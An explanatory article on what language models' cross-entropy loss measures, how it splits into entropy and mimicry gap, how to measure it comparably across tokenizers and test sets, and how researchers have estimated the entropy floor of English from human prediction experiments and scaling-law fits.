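# Cross-entropy loss as a measure of how closely language models mimic human text, and when it implies human-level capability

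## What the loss measures and how it splits in two

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers train it to predict what comes next in a very large body of writing, most of it by people, and they track its error with a number called the cross-entropy loss. A lower loss means the model's predictions are closer to the way people write. People write scientific papers, software and legal arguments as well as small talk, so researchers have asked whether the loss could fall low enough to show that a model can do what the writers can, including scientific research.

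In February 2023, Barnett and Besiroglu posed the question in this form and proposed a way to answer it in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, written for Epoch, a research group that studies trends in AI. Researchers could already forecast the loss of larger models with some success, but they could not tell from a forecast loss of, say, 1.9 what a model would be able to do. Barnett and Besiroglu suggested reading the loss as a measure of how hard the model's output is to tell from human work, on the assumption that "indistinguishability implies competence". They did not claim the reverse, since a program can play superb Go in a style nobody would mistake for a person's. In *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere applied the idea to science, writing that if it takes several whole papers to tell a model from a talented scientist,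 that is enough to conclude that the model can do research as well as the scientist.

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's loss measurements in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) and argued that developers should use the loss to compare models and to inform shared safety standards.

### Working out a loss

A model handles text in tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. At each position it takes the tokens so far and gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. To score the model, look up the probability it gave to the token that the writer actually used, and take the negative natural logarithm. A probability of 1 scores 0, a probability of one half scores 0.69, and one in a hundred scores 4.61. The average over all the tokens is the cross-entropy loss, or "loss" for short, in nats per token. (A nat is the unit of information that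 goes with natural logarithms. With base-2 logarithms the unit is the bit, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.)

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, illustrates the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Treat each word as one token, start scoring at the second, and suppose that a model gives these probabilities:

| Text so far | Actual next token | Probability | Negative log (nats) |
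|---|---|---|---|
| I | really | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| I really | like | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| I really like | chocolate | 0.01 | 4.61 |

The scores add up to 10.13, so the loss on this sentence is 10.13 / 3, or about 3.38 nats per token.

Many publications instead report perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss. Here it is about 29, meaning that on average the model did as well as if it had been guessing among 29 equally likely tokens. Log-perplexity is another name for the loss. The two scales carry the same information but look different on a chart, because a fixed drop in loss cuts perplexity by a fixed percentage. A drop of 0.1 nats, for example, cuts it by about 10% whatever the starting loss.

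The word "chocolate" contributes the most to the total loss, and no improvement in the model would reduce its contribution to zero, because the writer might have liked tea or running instead. Some of the loss comes from the model's poor predictions, and the rest comes from the unpredictability of the text itself.

### Entropy and the mimicry gap

A short derivation separates the two. Fix a context, and let $p(x)$ be the probability that human text continues with token $x$ and $q(x)$ the probability that the model gives to $x$. Human writers produce $x$ a fraction $p(x)$ of the time, and each time the model scores $-\log q(x)$, so the average loss is

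$$H(p,q) = -\sum_x p(x)\log q(x).$$

Now add and subtract $\sum_x p(x)\log p(x)$ and collect terms:

$$H(p,q) = \underbrace{-\sum_x p(x)\log p(x)}_{H(p)} + \underbrace{\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}}_{D(p\|q)}.$$

$H(p)$ is the entropy of human text, which measures how unpredictable the text is even to someone who knows the exact probabilities. $D(p\|q)$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from human text to the model, which is the average of $\log(p/q)$ over what humans write. It is never negative, and it is zero only when $q$ equals $p$.

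If people continue a context in one of two ways, equally often, the entropy is $\log 2$, or 0.693 nats. A model that assigns the two continuations probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.223 nats half the time and 1.609 the other half, for an average of 0.916. This average exceeds the entropy by 0.223 nats, which is the KL divergence. A perfect model would assign 0.5 to each continuation and still have a loss of 0.693 nats.

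In running text the context changes with every token, so both quantities have to be averaged over contexts. *A Markov Categorical Framework for Language Modeling* (2025) gives the averaged version of the identity, which has the same form. The average entropy is the entropy floor, the lowest loss any predictor could reach on that kind of text with that much context. The loss minus the entropy floor is the mimicry gap.

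Training can shrink only the gap, because it adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine $q$, and $H(p)$ does not depend on $q$. But the floor does depend on the context the model is given. If the writer of the chocolate sentence had mentioned a sweet shop a line earlier, the last word would have been easier to guess. A high floor also does not necessarily mean that the subject is hard. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, gives the example of computer code. A specification may completely determine what a program must do, but programmers still differ over variable names, layout and method, so the next token stays uncertain.

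The order of $p$ and $q$ matters too, because the loss is an average over human text. It heavily penalizes a model that gives very low probability to things people do write, but penalizes a model much less for giving some probability to things they never would. Suppose the model in the two-way example gives 0.45 to each human continuation and the remaining 0.10 to gibberish that no person would write. Its gap is only 0.105 nats, less than half that of the model with 0.8 and 0.2, even though one in ten of its continuations would be immediately recognizable as not human. If the order were reversed, so that the average was taken over what the model writes, the divergence would be infinite.

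Researchers can compute the loss from just a sample of human text and the model's probabilities for it. Computing the entropy or the gap requires $p$, the true probabilities of human continuations. The toy case specified $p$, but nobody knows it for real text, so researchers measure the loss and have to estimate how much of it is entropy and how much is the gap.

### Prediction as compression

Pachocki describes training a language model as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) explain this equivalence in *Language Modeling Is Compression* through arithmetic coding, a method that turns any predictor into a lossless text compressor. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible next tokens in proportion to the model's probabilities. It keeps the slice that belongs to the actual token, divides that slice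 the same way for the next token, and so on. The width of the final slice is the product of the probabilities the model assigned to the actual tokens, and naming a number inside a slice of width $w$ takes about $-\log_2 w$ bits.

For "really like chocolate" after "I", the width $w$ is 0.02 × 0.20 × 0.01, or 0.00004, and the code is about 15 bits long, compared with 176 bits in ordinary text storage. A decoder with the same model can retrace the slices to recover the words. Since $-\log_2 w$ is the summed loss in bits, lowering the loss is the same as shortening the file. The mimicry gap is the number of bits wasted by using the wrong probabilities. In the two-way example, a perfect model uses 1 bit per choice, and the model with 0.8 and 0.2 uses 1.32.

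*Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) traces the use of neural networks for text compression to Schmidhuber and Heil, who coupled a small character-predicting network to a coder in 1996. In *Compression and Intelligence* (2026), Greene used Qwen3, a family of Chinese open-weight models, to compress news articles published a year after the models' release. Raw text takes 8 bits per byte. The standard program gzip reduced this to 3.03, while the smallest and largest Qwen3 models Greene tried reduced it to 0.80 and 0.60. This is impractical for saving disk space because the decoder also needs the model, and even the smallest takes up 600 megabytes, compared with one megabyte for the news sample. The model's size does not matter when the aim is to measure how well it predicts text it was not trained on.

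### How the loss falls with scale

Larger models with more training data reach lower losses, and the fall is regular enough to fit with a formula, a scaling law. The one that Barnett and Besiroglu used comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. This team at the AI company DeepMind trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted

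$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}},$$

where $L$ is the loss, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens (no relation to the $D$ of the KL divergence). $A$, $B$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that come out of the fit. The term with $N$ is the penalty for a model of limited size, which could not match human text perfectly even with ideal training. The term with $D$ is the penalty for training it on a limited amount of text for a limited number of steps. Both shrink towards zero as $N$ and $D$ grow, and what remains is the fitted floor $E$, which Hoffmann and colleagues say should correspond to the entropy of natural text.

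So the scaling law has the same form as the decomposition, with $E$ in place of the entropy floor and the sum of the other two terms in place of the mimicry gap. The team's fit gave $A$ = 406.4, $B$ = 410.7, $\alpha$ = 0.34, $\beta$ = 0.28 and $E$ = 1.69. For Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model they then trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, these constants imply a size penalty of 0.08 nats and a data penalty of 0.16, for a loss of about 1.94. The floor makes up almost nine-tenths of that loss, and doubling the training data would lower it by only 0.03 nats.

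In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) had already warned against reading a flattening curve like this as a sign of diminishing returns. They interpreted the constant in their scaling laws as the entropy of the data and the shrinking part as the KL divergence, on the assumption that an infinitely large model with unlimited data could match the data exactly. On this reading, the remaining KL divergence is what matters, even when it is small compared with the entropy. Their evidence came from image models that they trained further to classify pictures. Classification kept improving with model size even where the loss on generating images had almost levelled off. They could not yet get a meaningful estimate of the entropy for language.

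### Base models and post-training

All of this describes a base model, which is a model that has only been through pretraining, its first long stage of training on text. A base model continues whatever text it receives, so it may well follow a question with more questions, as a page of exam problems would. Developers turn it into an assistant by post-training, and *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes the usual stages. The model first learns to imitate demonstrations of good answers, then to favour the kind of answer that people prefer when they compare two. Finally, in reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks and a program checks the results, for instance by running tests on its code.

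None of these stages is designed to match human text, and they tend to make the match worse. *BehaviorBox* (2025) reports that perplexity was more than 4 higher for the chat version of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model than for the base model, and nearly 3 higher for the chat version of a comparable OLMo model. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) compares a model's perplexity on human dialogue with its perplexity on its own output, which should be close if the model mimics people well. The two were close for base models, but post-trained models had markedly higher perplexity on human text than on their own output. The loss is therefore best measured on base models, but nearly all the systems that write software and attempt research have been through post-training.

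### From a loss to a claim about ability

Anyone who wants to say that a model's loss is low enough for it to do science has a fair amount of work to do after computing the loss:

1. Measure it on text the model has not seen, in a way that allows comparison with models that divide text into different tokens.
2. Estimate the entropy floor. On the Chinchilla figures, an error of 0.1 nats in the floor would move the gap from 0.25 to 0.15 or 0.35.
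3. Convert the gap into an amount of text, namely how many tokens a judge would need to read before telling the model from a human with confidence.
4. Argue that a model which passes for human over that length has the writers' abilities. Barnett and Besiroglu assume this, and no measurement of loss can establish it.
5. If no existing model has a gap that small, forecast how much computation it would take to train one.
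6. Check the argument against experience, by seeing whether models with lower loss have in fact done better on tasks.
7. Allow for post-training, which can change what a model does without improving its predictions of human text.

How reliably the loss curves that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026 indicate ability depends on these steps. The case for limiting AI development by loss depends on them too, because a regulator would have to choose a loss threshold and say what a model below it could do.

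## Measuring the loss so that models can be compared

Two models' losses are comparable only if both come from the same text, scored in the same way. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a collection of documents of the kind the claim is about, such as scientific papers for a claim about science.
2. Make sure that the model did not see them in training.
3. Run the base model over each document and record the probability it gives to each actual token.
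4. Add up the negative logarithms of those probabilities.
5. Divide the total by the size of the text, in a unit that does not depend on how the model cuts text into tokens. The usual unit is the byte, which holds one letter or space of plain English.

### From nats per token to bits per byte

Developers use different tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. A model with longer tokens makes fewer predictions per page, but each prediction covers more text and so tends to have a higher loss. Tan, Li and Shen (2026) tested 80 base models in *Uncheatable Eval* and found that their tokens averaged 3.8 to 4.5 bytes on English fiction, 2.7 to 3.7 on C++ code, and 1.9 to 4.2 on encyclopedia articles in languages other than English. Two models at the ends of that last range could predict an article equally well and still differ by more than a factor of two in nats per token.

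Dividing by bytes removes this effect. The conversion, which *Byte Language Models* (2026) sets out, is

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{\text{loss in nats per token}}{\text{bytes per token} \times \ln 2}.$$

Suppose two models read the same text:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss (nats per token) | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Bytes per token | 4 | 4.5 |
| Bits per byte | 0.325 | 0.321 |

Per token, model A looks 10% better. Per byte, model B is slightly ahead, and it would compress the text into a smaller file.

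Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) show in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* that bits per byte depends somewhat on the tokenizer, although many researchers describe it as independent. They consider untrained models that spread their probability evenly over the whole vocabulary. With 200,000 possible tokens, such a model has a loss of 17.6 bits on every token, so a tokenizer that covers the text in fewer tokens gives a better score before the model has learned anything. The scores for two published tokenizers with vocabularies of that size, one of which allows tokens to run across several words, differed by 0.88 bits per byte on English web text. This advantage arises because developers make common strings into single tokens, which builds some knowledge of the language into the tokenizer.

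Schaeffer and Koyejo also prove that any metric that removes this head start, so that all untrained models tie, must either give different scores to two systems with identical predictions or give a wrong prediction as good a score as the true distribution. Another popular metric, the unigram-normalized loss, subtracts the loss of a predictor that uses only each token's frequency. Its supporters cited a correlation of 0.989 with bits per character. Schaeffer and Koyejo found that this correlation came from mixing small and large models. After they removed the effect of model size, it fell to 0.057, and different vocabularies scored best on the two metrics.

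The head start does little harm when judging mimicry. A reader trying to tell a model's writing from a person's sees the text, not the tokens, so the relevant measure is bits per byte, which reflects the probability that the model and tokenizer together give to the text. The head start matters more when crediting a difference to the model alone. Schaeffer and Koyejo studied 85 models that shared a design and training documents but used different tokenizers. On four benchmarks, differences in bits per byte accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in the models' scores.

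Bytes are also a poor unit for comparing languages, since the standard encoding uses one byte for an English letter and three for most Chinese characters. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) therefore also reports bits per sentence on translations of the same sentences, so that the content is the same in every language.

### Text the model has already seen

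A model that trained on the test text can recite some of it, which lowers the loss without making the model any better at predicting new text. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*. They trained models of 34 million to 344 million parameters on web text with between 0 and 3,162 added copies of MATH, a test set of 5,000 competition problems with solutions. For each number of copies, they fitted a scaling law to the loss on the solutions. The law's floor, which is the lowest loss it predicts at any scale, was 3.594 with no copies and 0.0347 with 316. With a single copy, which made up about one token in 5,000 of the largest model's training data, almost all the models had a loss below the floor fitted for no copies.

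A floor fitted to such small models is probably far above the real entropy of the solutions, so the models could get below it without recalling the solutions perfectly. But an analyst who used 3.594 as the entropy floor would have calculated a negative mimicry gap, which is impossible for a model that has not seen the text. When the team reworded the problems or changed their numbers, the models' accuracy fell back to that of models that had never seen the test.

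Developers can search their training data for leaked test items. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) takes 50-character stretches of a test item, starting a new one at each word, and counts how many occur anywhere in the training text. It labels an item clean if fewer than 20% occur and dirty if at least 80% do. *FLUX* (2026) describes a search of about 62 million training documents that found 243 overlapping with nine benchmarks. The MATH experiment suggests that even such a small share can matter.

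Outsiders usually have no access to the training data, so they test on text written after the model was trained. Tan and colleagues collected 7,000 samples in July 2026, 500 in each of 14 categories that include fiction, news, scientific papers and code. Newly collected text may still have appeared in the training data, because developers do not always disclose when that data ends and a new page may copy an old one. Once the samples are public, later models may also train on them.

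Old and new text can also differ in how hard they are to predict. *Nacrith* (2026) describes a compressor built around a small language model released in October 2024. The compressor needed 0.918 bits per byte for a nineteenth-century literary text that has long been a standard compression test, and 0.723 for a British government report from October 2025. The opposite result might have looked like proof that the model had memorized the older text. A fair check for memorization compares old and new documents of the same kind.

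Repeated text within the test collection can also distort the average loss and make the sample look larger than it is. If 200 code files open with the same licence notice, the notice counts 200 times, and a model that has memorised it gets a lower average loss. Tan and colleagues remove near-duplicates before scoring.

### Corpus, context and formatting

The choice of text can change the result more than the choice of model. Tan and colleagues report scores as a percentage of the original file size, which can be multiplied by 0.08 to get bits per byte. Gemma-4-31B, the best model in their overall ranking, scored 3.16% on C++ code and 9.17% on English fiction, or 0.253 and 0.734 bits per byte. If a test set is half C++ and half fiction by size, raising the share of code to 60% lowers Gemma's loss by 0.048 bits per byte. That is about the same as its overall lead over Qwen3.5-9B-Base, a model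 less than a third of its size.

Unusual prose can be harder still to predict. In Greene's test, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model needed 0.60 bits per byte for recent news and 1.87 for James Joyce's *Finnegans Wake*.

The mix of text also affects rankings. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base beat Gemma-4-31B on mathematics papers, 5.78% to 5.98% (lower is better), but lost on fiction, 9.73% to 9.17%. Across all 80 models, scores on different kinds of text rose and fell together. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* also found strong correlations between losses on web text, code and a miscellaneous mix. But after Tan and colleagues subtracted what each model's overall score predicted, the remaining differences on code and news were almost uncorrelated. A test on one kind of text therefore ranks models well in general but is a poor guide to a particular model's strengths. OpenAI's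 published series is one such test, since it uses a fixed set of the company's own code, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026).

The choice of context length also affects the loss. The start of a document is hard to predict because the model has little earlier text to use, so cutting documents into short pieces raises the loss. In a separate test on scientific papers, Tan and colleagues scored documents of up to 32 kibibytes (about 33,000 bytes). Qwen3-8B-Base's loss was 0.136 bits per byte lower in the second half of that range than between the first and second kibibyte. The loss of RWKV7-G1J-7.2B, which compresses earlier text into a fixed-size memory, fell by only 0.101. RWKV7's loss was 0.005 bits per byte lower than Qwen3's near the start but 0.029 higher near the end, so RWKV7 would do better in a test on short passages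 and Qwen3 in a test on long ones. The entropy floor also falls as context grows, so anyone calculating a mimicry gap has to use the same context length for the loss and the floor.

Cutting every document after a fixed number of tokens makes the comparison depend on the tokenizer again. Yuan, Shao and Li (2025), in *Information Capacity*, stop at 1,024 tokens, which is 4,096 bytes for a model with 4 bytes per token and 4,608 for one with 4.5. The second model is tested on more text and has more context for its predictions. Tan and colleagues avoid this by shortening each sample until it fits a common limit under eight tokenizers, so every model is tested on the same passage.

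Formatting changes the number of bytes as well as the predictions. Suppose a model's total loss on a 1,000-byte program is 260 bits, or 0.26 bits per byte, and someone replaces the program's 50 tabs with four spaces each. The file grows to 1,150 bytes, but the model can predict the indentation easily, so the total loss hardly rises and the loss per byte drops to about 0.23. Per-byte comparisons are informative only if the preprocessing and scoring rules agree, as *Language Models Without a Trainable Input Embedding Table* (2026) notes. Formatting can also make text very different from what a base model was trained on. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that Qwen3-1.7B-Base produced gibberish in response to prompts in chat format, because that format's special markers are introduced in post-training. Wrapping test documents in such markers will make the measured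 loss too high.

### Putting an error bar on the loss

A test collection is a sample, and a different sample would give a slightly different loss. To estimate how different, compute the bits per byte $x_i$ of each of $n$ documents of equal length and take the standard deviation $s$ of those numbers. The standard error of the mean is then

$$\text{SE} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}},$$

and the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% confidence interval. If the documents differ in length, the tester can instead redraw the sample of documents at random many times and see how much the overall score varies. The calculation should count documents and not tokens. Tokens from the same document tend to be easy or hard together, so treating them as independent makes the error bar much too narrow.

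*One Byte, One Token* (2026) reports an English score of 0.587 bits per byte with a standard error of 0.017, from 96 passages of 4,096 bytes each. The 95% interval runs from about 0.55 to 0.62, which is far too wide to separate models A and B in the example above. The standard deviation across passages must have been about 0.17, so reducing the standard error to 0.002 would take about 7,000 passages, or 28 megabytes of text.

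Comparing two models takes less text if both read the same passages. A version of the same paper's model, retrained to read single bytes instead of tokens, scored 0.549 with a standard error of 0.014. If the two scores were independent, the difference of 0.038 would have a standard error of $\sqrt{0.017^2 + 0.014^2}$, or 0.022, and could easily be due to chance. But a passage that is hard for one version is usually hard for the other, so subtracting the scores passage by passage removes this shared difficulty. If those differences had a standard deviation of 0.05, the standard error would be only 0.005.

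However, an error bar does not account for bias. Unlike the original, the retrained version had been trained on text from the same source as the test passages, so the paper does not treat its lower loss as evidence of greater ability. Testing on more passages from that source would have narrowed the error bar without removing the bias.

### Why post-trained models get a misleading score

A tester can measure a post-trained model's loss on ordinary text, but the result is hard to interpret. In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) compared Llama 2 and OLMo base models with versions trained further, by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to give answers that people prefer. The RLHF versions were worse at predicting text from nine collections, even chat transcripts. More training on the target text did not close the gap.

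On their own output, though, these versions gave the most likely next token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well under 0.7 for the base models. These versions had concentrated their probability on a narrow style of answer, which left too little for the other things people write.

A model's average loss can also rise even as the model gets better at predicting some words and phrases. *BehaviorBox* found 26 groups of words and phrases on which a Llama 2 model and its chat version differed, and the chat version predicted 17 of them better, despite its much higher overall perplexity. A higher loss after post-training may therefore reflect a change in style more than lost knowledge, and comparing one company's base model with another's chat model would mix differences in style with differences in knowledge.

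### What counts as human text

Testing on new text avoids leaks, but new text is also more likely to come from an AI system. The curation steps that Tan and colleagues describe remove short, garbled and repeated samples but do not screen for AI authorship. One of the five test sets in *Information Capacity* contains only code that GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct generated. A low loss on that set shows that a model can imitate those two systems.

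AI-written text in a test set probably lowers the measured loss, because post-trained models write predictably. If a fifth of a test set were AI-written, and a model's loss were 0.3 bits per byte on that part and 0.6 on the human part, its overall loss would be 0.54, which is 10% lower than its loss on human text. The entropy floor would also fall, so an estimate based on older human writing would be too high.

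The effect would also differ between models. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) points out that recent base models such as Llama may have trained on other models' output, and compares the older davinci-002 to steel made before nuclear testing, which is free of fallout. On a test set from 2026, a newer model could beat davinci-002 partly because it has learned how chatbots write. Microsoft AI (2026) says it tried to remove AI-generated material from the 30 trillion tokens used to pretrain MAI-Thinking-1. Such a model might imitate people better and still score worse on a test set that mixes human and AI text.

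Testers could avoid both problems by using human writing that dates from before chatbots became common and has never been online, such as newly digitized letters or a company's old internal reports. Such text is much scarcer and less representative of how people write now. With recent public text, testers can at least score documents known to be written by people separately. Otherwise the loss measures how well a model predicts a mixture of human and machine writing, and a small gap between the model and that mixture does not show that the model writes like a person.

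## Estimating the lowest possible loss

No predictor, human or machine, can have an average loss below the entropy floor, so any predictor's loss on fresh text gives an upper bound on the floor. A lower bound is much harder to find. *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* (Liu, 2024) gives the example of a string of digits from deep in the decimal expansion of π. To a reader who does not recognize them, each digit looks like a random draw from ten, with an entropy of 2.3 nats. But a short program can compute them all, so their true entropy is zero. Some of the apparent randomness in human text could also be structure that no predictor has found yet, and no general method can rule that out.

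Anyone who wants more than an upper bound therefore has to assume something about the best possible predictor. Researchers have used people to approximate this predictor and have extrapolated the losses of trained models to infinite model size and training data.

### Guessing the next letter

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, published the first estimate based on human predictions in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951). He reduced English to 27 symbols, the 26 letters and the space. If all were equally likely, each would carry 4.76 bits. Tables of letter frequencies lowered this to 4.03 bits, and tables of letter pairs and triples lowered it to 3.32 and 3.1 bits. There were no tables for longer sequences, so Shannon relied on people's knowledge of how words, idioms and sentences usually continue.

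In Shannon's experiments, a subject saw the text up to some point and guessed the next letter until he or she got it right, and the number of guesses was recorded. In one run of 102 symbols, the subject needed one guess for 79 and more than five for only eight. For the main experiment, Shannon took 100 short samples from a biography, Dumas Malone's *Jefferson the Virginian*, and measured how the guesses improved as the subject knew more of the preceding letters. With 100 letters known, the first guess was right 80 times out of 100.

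To get from guesses to entropy, Shannon imagined that the subject had an identical twin who would always make the same guesses. Given only the list of guess counts, the twin could reconstruct the passage, since a 3 means the third letter that either of them would try. The list therefore holds as much information as the text. If $q_i$ is the fraction of letters that took $i$ guesses (with $q_{28}=0$), the entropy $F$ per letter satisfies

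$$\sum_{i=1}^{27} i\,(q_i-q_{i+1})\log_2 i \;\le\; F \;\le\; -\sum_{i=1}^{27} q_i\log_2 q_i.$$

Suppose a subject guesses 80% of the letters on the first try and the other 20% on the second. Every letter could be an 80:20 choice between two candidates, which makes the entropy 0.72 bits per letter. Or 60% of the letters could be certain and the other 40% even choices between two candidates, with half of that 40% taking a second guess, which makes the entropy only 0.40 bits per letter. The guess counts are the same in both cases, and the formula gives 0.40 and 0.72 as its lower and upper bounds.

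Shannon's own bounds, with 100 letters known, were 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. The upper bound holds for any subject, apart from sampling error. The proof of the lower bound assumes an ideal predictor, though Shannon argued from rough calculations that people came close enough. Liu points out that bad guessing can push the lower bound above the true entropy. If a text alternates between two symbols, its entropy is zero, but a subject who always guesses the wrong one first produces a "lower bound" of 2 bits. The text was also fairly easy to predict. Shannon found that people generally did somewhat worse on newspapers, scientific writing and poetry.

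### Betting on the next letter

Guess counts record which letters a subject thought more likely, but not by how much. Cover and King (1978), in *A convergent gambling estimate of the entropy of English*, got at the probabilities by having subjects bet. Before each letter, the subject divided their whole capital among the 27 symbols. The stake on the correct symbol paid 27 for 1, and the subject lost the other stakes. Putting a fraction $b(x)$ on the symbol that comes up therefore multiplies the capital by $27\,b(x)$, and a starting capital of 1 grows after $n$ letters to

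$$S_n = 27^n\, b(x_1)\,b(x_2)\cdots b(x_n).$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2 b(x_i) = \log_2 27-\frac{1}{n}\log_2 S_n.$$

The left side is the subject's cross-entropy loss in bits per letter, the same quantity that developers compute for a language model. Over a long text, this loss approaches the entropy if the subject bets according to the true probabilities, and is an upper bound on the entropy if the subject does not know them.

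Cover and King's estimate was about 1.3 bits per letter. *The Complexity and Entropy of Literary Styles* (Kontoyiannis, 1996) reports that Cover and King's subjects bet on 75 characters from a single sentence of the biography that Shannon had used. Individual scores ranged from 1.29 to 1.90 bits, and combining the bets gave between 1.25 and 1.35. But one sentence is a poor sample of English. When Kontoyiannis applied an automatic estimator to 75-character stretches from five of Jane Austen's sentences, the estimates ranged from 1.25 to 1.84 bits.

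Language models have since gone well below these upper bounds. In Greene's compression test, a 14-billion-parameter model compressed news articles published after its release to 0.60 bits per byte. That is less than half of Cover and King's figure, even though the model also had to predict capitals, digits and punctuation. It is about the same as Shannon's lower bound, but that bound applies to readers who have seen only 100 letters of one particular book, so later models can fall below it without contradicting it.

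### People against language models

These old experiments do not directly compare people with models, because people predicted letters in a biography, while models predict tokens in web pages. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments that do make a direct comparison. Both used paid volunteers and text from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages.

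In the first, 60 people made 18,530 guesses. Each saw a web page one token at a time and named the token they thought most likely to come next. They were right 29% of the time. GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020, was right 56% of the time on the same data, and GPT-Neo-125M, an open model with 125 million parameters, beat every participant. Practice did not help much. The seven people who guessed more than 500 tokens each, which takes about five hours, were still right only 26% to 32% of the time. Unfamiliarity with tokens may explain some of the difference, since the gap was considerably smaller on tokens that were whole words.

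Accuracy considers only the top guess, whereas the loss depends on the probability of the actual token. No person can write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens, so the second experiment asked for ratios. Each round showed up to 120 tokens of text and two candidates for the next token, one real and one from GPT-2 small, a model with 117 million parameters. Participants chose one of 11 probabilities, from 1% to 99%, that a given candidate was the real one. If $h(x)$ is a person's probability for token $x$, and $y$ is the token that actually came next, then because the probabilities sum to 1,

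$$h(y) = \frac{1}{\sum_x h(x)/h(y)}.$$

The researchers estimated the sum from around ten candidates per text, weighting each ratio by how likely GPT-2 small was to propose that candidate. They designed the scoring so that participants did best by ignoring that one candidate came from a model. They concluded from 1,640 comparisons by 54 people that people have a higher loss than GPT-2 small.

The experiment covered only 120 continuations, and Shlegeris and colleagues do not claim a precise figure for human loss. Sampling so few candidates makes anyone's loss look too low. In a check with about 40 candidates per text, the error reached 0.5 bits for very dissimilar models. But some participants found the scoring confusing, and people who state poorly calibrated probabilities will have a high loss even if they have a good sense of what comes next.

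Shlegeris and colleagues also reject an earlier claim that people have a perplexity of about 12, against 20.5 for GPT-3. The figure for people came from a study in which participants rated how human various sentences seemed. The study fitted a cubic curve to the ratings of some early language models and extrapolated it far beyond those ratings to the rating of human text.

### Why matching people at prediction is not the threshold

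GPT-Neo-125M predicts text as well as a person does, but it doesn't have human-level ability. This is possible because predicting a text as a reader is a different task from writing it. Let $p$ be the distribution of what people write and $h$ the distribution that a reader predicts. The reader's loss is $H(p) + D(p\|h)$, which is $D(p\|h)$ above the lowest possible loss, $H(p)$.

In the earlier example of two equally likely continuations, a reader who assigns them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 has a loss of 1.204 nats. The model that assigns 0.8 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.916, so it beats the reader, but its probabilities are still far from equal. A model that matched the writers by assigning 0.5 to each would reach the lowest possible loss, 0.693, which doesn't depend on how well the reader predicts.

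Shlegeris and colleagues note that writing coherently requires only one reasonable continuation, while prediction requires weighing all of them. Prediction also rewards knowing facts and habits of phrasing that have little to do with writing well. For example, a model that has memorized the names of thousands of minor footballers can predict match reports better than most journalists. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that models may predict text better than people because they store more general knowledge, and that they could still be poor at planning.

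In 2021, Barnett made a forecast by extrapolating perplexity to an estimated human level. The method he published with Besiroglu in 2023 instead uses the distance between the model's loss and the entropy floor, because that distance determines how hard it is to tell the model's text from human text. Experiments with human predictors can show only that the floor is no higher than the best human score, and models now provide tighter upper bounds than people do.

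### Extrapolating loss curves

Curve fitting estimates the floor, the lowest possible loss, from models' losses alone. Suppose that three models, each trained with 100 times as much computation as the one before, have losses of 3.00, 2.50 and 2.20 nats. If the gap between loss and floor follows a power law, it shrinks by the same factor each time. The only floor that fits is 1.75, which makes the gaps 1.25, 0.75 and 0.45, each 60% of the one before. This estimate is sensitive to small changes in the measurements. If the third loss were 2.22, less than 1% higher, the floor would be 1.86 and the third gap would be 0.36, about a fifth smaller.

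The extrapolation is safest when some models have already come close to the floor. For photographs shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels, Henighan and colleagues estimated a floor of 602 nats per image, and their billion-parameter models came within a few nats of it. Fitting the loss against model size and against computation gave nearly the same floor, 3.12 and 3.13 nats per token. For language, they fitted a power law with no constant term for the floor.

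Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues did estimate the lowest possible loss for language, $E$, at 1.69 nats. They fitted five constants, including $E$, to the final losses of their training runs, using an error measure that gives outliers less weight. The loss scale on their chart of these runs stops at 2.00, so $E$ is about 0.3 nats below any loss shown. In *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Sempere calls $E$ a "dangling parameter" because an analyst can estimate it only together with the other four constants.

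Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found in *Chinchilla Scaling* that the fit itself was wrong. They reconstructed the data by converting the published chart to a format that lists every point's position and colour, then reading the model size, computation and loss from these. The colours gave the loss to within about 0.01. They set aside five outliers and refitted the same formula to the other 240 runs, which gave $E$ = 1.817, $A$ = 482, $B$ = 2,085, $\alpha$ = 0.348 and $\beta$ = 0.366.

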